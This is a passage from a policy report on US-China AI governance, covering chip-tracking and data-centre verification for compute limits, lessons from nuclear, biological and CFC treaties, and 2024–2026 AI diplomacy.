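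### Terms for smaller states

MIRI's draft lets the United States and China amend the treaty without other countries' consent. France, for example, could lose the right to run a data centre because of an amendment it couldn't vote on. If it withdrew, it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters, and it would still face force if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects the existing balance of power, that a small group can act quickly, and that the council could admit more members.

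Plan A would make other countries observers with almost no say. In exchange, they would get data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it produced. The offer could be very valuable, but other countries would depend on the United States and China to keep honouring it after giving up the means to build frontier AI themselves. Stafford and Trager's objection to cash payments applies here too, because a country that can no longer compete has little leverage over the countries that pay it. A joint project among mid-sized countries would preserve some of their bargaining power, but it would add another entrant to the race.

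## Checking that a rival keeps an agreement

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both assume that the United States and China could each verify whether the other was keeping its word. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks.

### Why inspectors would count chips

A frontier model needs algorithms, data and compute. People can carry algorithms across borders in their heads, and anyone can copy data, but inspectors can count the chips that supply compute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that specialised AI chips greatly outperform other hardware, so a serious developer can hardly do without them. Few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only three firms produce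 the fast memory, only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors.

AI chips are harder to find than uranium in one respect, because from a distance they look like any other computers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for the buildings that house them. Searching is difficult because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most without AI chips, and developers may learn to train one model across many small sites.

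Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to chips already under monitoring, but they expect verification to fail first at finding undeclared chips.

The time estimates for the steps in the table come from Scher and Thiergart, except the one for checking use, which is from Harack and colleagues. The estimates assume strong political backing and count from the start of serious work.

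| Step | What works today | Time to develop the rest | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declaring chips** | Self-reporting | Under a year for a registry | How much compute each owner has |
| **Following new chips** | Records and factory inspections | No estimate | Production and customers |
| **Confirming location** | A basic version on Nvidia's H100 | 2–4 years | A chip's rough position |
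| **Inspecting sites** | Visits and cameras | 1–5 years for chips that show tampering | Layout and capacity |
| **Checking use** | Inspectors with close access | About 5 years for methods that protect secrets | Possibly models, code and data |
| **Finding undeclared sites** | Satellites, for large sites | No estimate | What the searching country's spies can see |

### Declaring chips and following new ones

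Outsiders could already check some of what owners declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a more thorough search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large ones.

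New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make them. Officials could record each chip as it went through testing, packaging and installation. If they could not track a factory's output, they could halt production there. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today, since nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips.

Checking paperwork would not be enough on its own. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of these companies could forge a document. Avellar and Grunewald therefore expect document checks to catch mainly unsophisticated smugglers (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Factory inspections would be more reliable but also more sensitive, because foreign inspectors in China would learn how many chips Huawei could obtain, and the US government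 would like to know that when it sets export controls.

### Confirming where a chip is

A trusted server could cheaply check a chip's location by timing the chip's replies. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million to develop and that the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing such a system, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

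In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the chip-tracking rules in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

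A system that catches smugglers might not stop a state from cheating. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in its place. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report warns that current chips were not built to resist a well-resourced attacker. Chips also cannot reply while in a warehouse or on a ship. Timing the replies has the great advantage of revealing only a chip's rough location and nothing about its work.

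A cruder method is to ask for the chip back. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that American officials choose serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If an owner has diverted a share *p* of its chips, *k* random requests will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, a random request for 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing some for inspection would cause little disruption. China would probably not send its chips to an American embassy, so a treaty between the two countries would need a neutral inspection site.

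### Inspecting sites

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres almost immediately, as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. They would count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. They would need to do more than read labels. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, after the real servers had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

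Inspectors can switch machines on and verify the chips' identity electronically. Video inspections would be cheaper, but AI can now fake live video. To counter this, Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking staff to do something unexpected on camera, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code.

A rival that visits a site learns its size and layout. That may be tolerable for a commercial data centre but not for one on a military base. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would be easier for new buildings than for existing ones.

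### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who has counted 10,000 chips still doesn't know whether they are serving customers or training a banned model. One solution is for the owner to log every job the chips run and for inspectors to check the log. The total chip time left unexplained must be too short to train such a model.

Inspectors have little margin for error. If they can account for 95 per cent of the computing time on 10,000 H100 chips, the remaining 5 per cent equals 500 chips running full-time. At 40 per cent of their top speed, those chips would take about two months to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

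Inspectors could check a computing job by running it again, but they would need the model, code and data, which its owner most wants to protect. Harack and colleagues propose a separate data centre that both countries have examined and trust. It would repeat the job and report only whether the owner had told the truth. They judge that inspectors cannot verify rules on what data centres compute today, but could after five years of serious effort.

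*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents the design of a device that could supply the evidence. The device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and makes a hash of all the data that passes. A hash is a short code that identifies data without revealing it. The owner keeps the data, while inspectors keep the hashes and can later pick some at random and require the owner to submit the matching data to the trusted facility. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such requests would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the misreporting.

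Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The device would make it harder to get a secret job's results out of the building but would not stop the job from running. Somebody would also have to check that the building had no other connections.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler physical limit. Owners could arrange their chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to customers but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs. Inspectors would not have to see any code. The limit would become less useful if developers found ways to train with less communication between chips.

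Another option is a secure processor beside each chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart expect these devices to take one to two years to develop, and about another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that states will probably be able to get round technical checks of this kind until researchers have made much more progress. They also worry about abuse, because a device that can monitor a chip may also be able to shut it down. They want several parties to approve any such action.

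Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about monitored chips because inspectors who are unsure what a site is doing can simply cut its power. But they do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. An American inspector in Inner Mongolia could switch off a data centre only if the Chinese government allowed it. A refusal would at least be a warning, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusing to cooperate as a violation in itself.

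### Finding undeclared sites

If every new chip came under monitoring, governments would only need to find the chips that already existed when the agreement began. How hard that would be depends mainly on how many of those chips are in one place.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Few buildings of its size |
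| **1,000** | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| **100** | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres with roughly 10,000 chips or more. They base this on a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all those below. They acknowledge that this is a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

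Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw about the same power day and night. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and a foreign government needs the utility's cooperation to see the records. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who is using it.

These limits assume that no state is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The Plan A team estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, but the remaining 1.5 per cent is about 300,000 chips, more than enough to fill such a site.

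Informants may matter more than satellites. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the most effective ways to find secret projects, and both are available now. He suggests offering informants' families asylum and paying informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Acting on a tip may reveal its source, so a government could hesitate to show its evidence to the country it accuses.

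### A secret training run in numbers

If a country that had joined an agreement secretly trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, it would use 100 times the computation allowed under MIRI's draft but a tenth of that allowed under two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, give figures that imply a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100, and a power draw of about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the servers and network. If the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed, the run takes

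10²⁶ / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

| Chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 150 MW | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| **10,000** | 15 MW | 9.5 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| **1,000** | 1.5 MW | 8 years | 9.5 months | 1 month |
| **100** | 0.15 MW | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Less precise arithmetic could make the chips about 2.5 times as fast. At that speed, the 10,000 chips would finish the run in about four months. The earlier figure of two years for 16 chips to reach 10²⁴ operations is also based on that speed.

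A country that wanted to move fast and stay hidden might choose about 10,000 chips. They would cost a little over $300 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. That is one in 2,000 of the world's AI chips, so they could easily be among the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. The building would be harder to hide, because it would draw a steady 15 megawatts and need cooling equipment that is unusual for its size.

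The run would also need people. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would have nearly five interruptions a day, or almost 1,400 over 9.5 months. Some would need a technician to replace or reconnect something by hand, and any technician could become an informant. This is one reason Teague and colleagues think a secret data centre is more likely to be on land than under the sea.

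None of these signs proves a violation, but a rival has months to put them together. If it had a 4 per cent chance of discovering the project each month, its chance over the whole run would be about 32 per cent. Gan's example of a pause required about that chance to deter cheating, although a discovery in the last month might come too late. With 100,000 chips, the run would last only a month but would be much easier to detect.

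### Why chip limits weaken as algorithms improve

If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take a ninth as many in two years. A secret project could then train it in 9.5 months with about 1,100 chips, instead of the 10,000 needed today, in a building that could be mistaken for a supermarket. With faster chips, the building could be even smaller.

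Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but a lower limit covers more small sites, and more people would be able to break it. For example, 100 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 9.5 months, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility of that size fits in a 12-metre container. A limit of 10²⁷ would be far easier to police but would allow much more capable models.

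For this reason, MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training.

### Watching research itself

Scher examines how governments could verify a ban on some kinds of AI research, without deciding which kinds to ban. He lists 28 measures, a few of which support compliance rather than check it. The main difficulty is that some research needs few chips. He cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to learn which are useful.

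Inspectors could review the code for every large training run on monitored chips. If a run used an unfamiliar method, they could ask where the method came from. A secret laboratory might still make discoveries but would have trouble using them on the largest computers.

Scher would also monitor the researchers, who probably number in the tens of thousands. Governments could interview them and have several employees at each company sign statements that no banned work was taking place. Both measures would be easy to introduce. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants. AI systems could screen the companies' code and alert a human only when they found something suspicious, although someone would have to make sure the companies submitted all of it. Scher gives no timetable for the measures that need more research.

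He guesses that a ban would cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law, but he calls this figure speculative. The size of the cut would also depend on whether governments were willing to punish their own researchers.

Checking compliance could seriously harm privacy and science. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance, submit papers for review before publication, and use work computers that record what they do. Under the strictest version, they would work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher also considers polygraph tests, though he notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that careless rules could obstruct work that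 nobody meant to ban. Medical researchers, for example, might find a better way to train their models that also improves the training of general ones.

Monitoring AI systems that do research raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but the systems are easy to copy and harder to find. Today a secret project needs both chips and experts, and an expert may reveal it. Scher expects that a project will need only chips once AI can do the research, so he considers secret data centres the hardest problem for research bans too.

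## What past agreements between rivals show

Inspections that reassured China about American AI projects could also reveal which buildings to attack in a war. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control.

### The danger of being inspected

Arms races are expensive for both sides, so both could gain by agreeing to stop, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. They argue that states refuse because inspectors would also see other things, such as weak defences, which a rival could exploit.

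In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Suppose that in each period a secret weapons programme costs *k* and succeeds with probability *a*, and that success is worth *G* to the cheat. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability *t*. A finished weapon always comes to light. Let *S* be what the two sides save by keeping the deal, all of which the monitoring state can offer as a reward. Leaving out discounting, the deal can deter cheating if

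(*a* + *t*(1 − *a*))*S* ≥ *aG* − *k*.

With *a* = 0.1, *k* = 1, *S* = 10 and *G* = 50, the rival needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting cheating. If the weapon is worth 100 to the cheat instead of 50, the rival needs 89 per cent. If any inspection that gives more than a 60 per cent chance would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, the deal works for the weapon worth 50 but not for the one worth 100. If AGI would bring a decisive advantage, *G* is very large.

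Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether states were complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state whose cheating was fully visible would gain no more than it could have gained without a deal. This may not hold for a pause in AI development, because growing compute can leave rivals less time to respond to cheating than they had when the pause began. Gan estimates that a pause is worth keeping for 18.9 months, but the estimate includes only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes. A government that feared exposure would abandon the pause sooner.

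Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to his Special Security Office. The office was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, so inspectors needed access to it. But it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

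Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have detected the switch. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise of help against Germany.

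The third setting is the Cold War. The arms races in these settings together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but it doesn't show that fear of inspection caused all the spending. Other explanations also fit some of the evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in the 1972 SALT I agreement. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives more weight to a change in the missiles themselves. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept many of them in underground silos, which looked nothing like the launch pads of its space rockets.

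### Racing against an imagined lead

In the late 1950s, the United States hurried to catch up with a Soviet missile force that hardly existed. This "missile gap" shows what can happen when a state lacks clear information about its rival. The mistake was useful to the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, and to John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election. American spy planes had found few missiles, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so people who believed in the gap could assume that the rest were in areas the planes had missed. Satellites soon covered much more of the country, and in September 1961 American intelligence sharply cut its estimate of the Soviet force.

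The correction did not stop the build-up, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It also announced how far ahead it was, which gave the Soviet Union a real reason to catch up. Historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because of this imbalance.

The belief that China is racing to superintelligence could be a similar mistake, and it too has supporters who benefit from it. Photographs could settle the argument about missiles, but a photograph of Huawei's data centre at Horinger only helps analysts estimate how many chips the centre holds. It doesn't show what the chips are used for.

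### The Baruch Plan: control before trust

In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a group of American experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed giving a United Nations authority control of the world's uranium and of all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

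Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no country could veto. The experts had left punishments out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the veto probably mattered little in practice, since the only real penalty for a great power was war.

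The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up anything. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying all atomic bombs within three months, when only the United States had any. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it was never adopted.

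A fairer sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin would never have given it up. By the middle of 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe write, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. They think any of several causes could have produced the failure, and warn against drawing too much from one case. Still, the case suggests that China would resist an AI agreement that began with a survey of its chips while American developers carried on as before.

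The episode also offers some hope, because the United States officially proposed giving up nuclear weapons within a year of Hiroshima, while it was still the only country that had them. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to the shock of the bomb and the war. AI has so far produced no comparable shock.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: unequal terms

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the main ban by the end of 1966, but many countries objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Stafford and Trager recount that the superpowers won these countries over by adding a duty to share peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that inspections would not hold back their economies.

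Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Vaynman and Volpe think states could accept this because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not expect them to learn about the country's wider defences. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow. AI data centres are less isolated, since the same building may serve banks, hospitals and an army.

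It is hard to tell how much the benefits helped. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. One also finds that treaty members are less likely to start a weapons programme, but this may be because countries that do not want the bomb are more willing to join. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

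*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Such arms control is therefore a reasonable precedent for the United States and China restricting everyone else's AI. It is much weaker evidence of whether either country would accept second place to the other.

### The INF Treaty: intrusive inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were carried on trucks, so satellites could lose track of them. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could then have visited secret American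 factories.

Later, narrower proposals gave inspectors continuing access to only one production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew they might miss some cheating. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman point out that the same two governments reached an agreement only after inspections no longer seemed dangerous. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime and wanted better relations for other reasons too, so the new inspections don't fully explain the agreement.

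Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended on schedule ten years later. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 but didn't withdraw until 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that Washington tends to avoid acting on violations in order to protect the arms-control process, and the five-year delay gives that complaint some support. A delay that long would be too slow in Gan's example, where a country has about a year at most to respond to a secret AI breakout.

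The amount of inspection needed is also a political question. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a government's judgement about how much doubt it could tolerate. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

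### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but set up no inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States gave up little by joining, because President Nixon had ended the country's offensive programme in 1969.

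The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted the programme existed in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

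The Biological Weapons Convention failed to reveal the Soviet programme, which had begun decades before it. Inspections would have struggled too because, as Daley points out, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Later talks on adding verification failed, partly over commercial secrets. A ban on AI research would be similarly hard to verify, because a small group can do useful work with ordinary-looking equipment.

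### The Montreal Protocol: substitutes, trade and payments

In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. At first they planned only to halve use of the main CFCs. In 1990 they strengthened the agreement to require a complete phase-out, and eventually every country joined.

Three features made it easier to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, so the largest producers did not have to leave the business. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which made staying out costly. Richer members also paid poorer ones to switch and gave them more time. Similar trade rules could work for AI chips. But a developer that gave up AGI would have no substitute of comparable value to sell, and paying the United States or China to give it up would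 be extremely expensive.

Atmospheric measurements also helped verify compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after China tightened enforcement. Scientists abroad could not detect a secret training run this way because it leaves no such trace in the air.

### Beyond the famous treaties

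Studying only celebrated agreements makes arms control look easier than it is, because it leaves out the weapons that states failed to limit. To avoid this, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. They asked whether outsiders could tell military versions from civilian ones, and how widely armies and businesses used them. Agreement is hardest when military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is widely used.

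They put five technologies in this "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the flawed convention of 1972. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused and struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless.

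Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to join this group. The forecast is plausible, but their sample gives it limited support. Five technologies are not many, and the full sample of 24 excludes technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as electricity, which AI resembles in many of its uses. A limit on all large training runs would also avoid part of the difficulty, because inspectors would not have to separate military projects from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could similarly have made tanks easier to control in the 1930s by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have had to give up cars and lorries.

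### How AGI compares

| Technology | What outsiders can count | Producers | Civilian value | Speed of change | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bombs, 1946** | Mines and large plants | One country | Uncertain | Fast | Wide |
| **Nuclear technology, 1968** | Reactors and fuel | Few countries | Mainly electricity | Moderate | Wide |
| **Biological weapons, 1972** | Very little | Potentially many countries | High for related technology | Moderate, then fast | Wide |
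| **INF missiles, 1987** | Missiles and factories | Two countries | None | Slow | Enough for a deal |
| **CFCs, 1987** | Output, trade and traces in the air | Few large companies | High, but replaceable | Slow | Growing |
| **AGI, 2026** | Chips and large data centres | Few frontier developers and chip factories | Very high | Very fast | Disputed |

One reason for hope is that inspectors can count chips, which is why Scher and colleagues consider limits on training verifiable. Gan adds that cooperation is easier when the players are few and share a large stake, as the United States and China would in a pause. Daley places large computing clusters between missiles and biotechnology because they are big and visible, like missile silos, but can do both permitted and forbidden work in the same building, as fermenters can.

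These precedents are weaker guides to governing AGI because AI is commercially valuable and advances quickly. The superpowers could scrap their INF missiles without closing a profitable industry, whereas AI companies earn billions from the same computers they use to develop AGI. Experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments agreed on a complete test ban in 1996. If algorithms keep improving at their past rate, a limit on training compute would become obsolete in far less time.

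The value of winning may also differ between the nuclear and AI races. Once a country can destroy its attacker after absorbing a first strike, more warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop adding to a country's power. Daley therefore doubts that agreements based on parity would work in a race that might end in a lasting monopoly. He thinks the two governments could more plausibly agree to warn each other of large training runs, provided neither expects a small lead to last.

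Past agreements support limits on large computing clusters more strongly than bans on research, which look more like the Biological Weapons Convention. Even for clusters, they are better precedents for an agreement that governments can revise quickly than for one meant to last decades. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting how states use them instead of what states build. Red lines against AI attacks on hospitals, for example, need no inspectors inside data centres. However, states can respond only after the harm, which may be tolerable for a cyberattack but not for a system that nobody can switch off.

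## What international talks on AI have produced

The Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow differed in how much they required of each side. A *statement* sets out what governments believe or want, such as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's declaration in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war. A *channel* gives them a way to talk, such as the hotline of 1963. A *commitment* is a promise about their own conduct, such as the one both governments made in 1971 to tell each other immediately about any nuclear accident that might start a war. A *checkable commitment* adds an agreed way to find out whether the other side is keeping its promise, such as the inspections under the INF Treaty.

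International talks on AI have produced many statements, some communication channels and very few commitments. None of the outcomes in the table lets one state check what another is doing with frontier AI.

| Date | Talks | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2023** | Bletchley summit | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Statement |
| **May 2024** | US and China, Geneva | One meeting, no joint text | Channel that lapsed |
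| **May 2024** | Seoul summit | Developers promise safety frameworks | Commitment by companies |
| **November 2024** | US and China, Lima | Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Statement |
| **February 2025** | Paris summit | Declaration without the US or Britain | Statement |
| **February 2026** | New Delhi summit | Voluntary declaration | Statement |
| **May 2026** | US and China, Beijing | Plan to hold talks | Channel, promised |
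| **September 2026** | US and China, Washington | Regular dialogue and a line for incidents | Channels |
| **November 2026** | US and China, Shenzhen | Spoken understanding on military decisions | Possibly a commitment |
| **November 2026** | UN arms conference, Geneva | Start of work on rules for autonomous weapons | Channel for negotiating |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round. Brookings cites how the meeting stalled as a reason to pair senior officials with technical experts in future delegations.

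Six months later, after a summit in Lima, both governments reported that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two accounts used nearly the same words, which suggests that officials had negotiated them. But affirming a need falls short of promising to meet it, and neither side can inspect the other's launch procedures. The wording also doesn't cover the systems that advise the humans, so a president who had only a few minutes to decide and saw only what an AI system reported would still count as controlling the decision.

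### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists the results, including deals on aircraft, beef and poultry, but does not mention AI. Two days later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted China's foreign ministry as saying that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI. According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), nobody signed anything on AI guardrails. The talks went ahead in September, which shows that the agreement to hold them was real.

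The talks took place in New York between the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, which overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had more accurately described the planned talks as the first under the Trump administration. Bessent and He also handle tariffs, so they had the authority to make a deal but had to divide their attention between AI and trade.

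Xi then came to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September each government published its own list of results. The lists are the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both lists' passages on AI, which match closely but not completely.

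| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Communication channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **What counts as an incident** | Not defined | Not defined |

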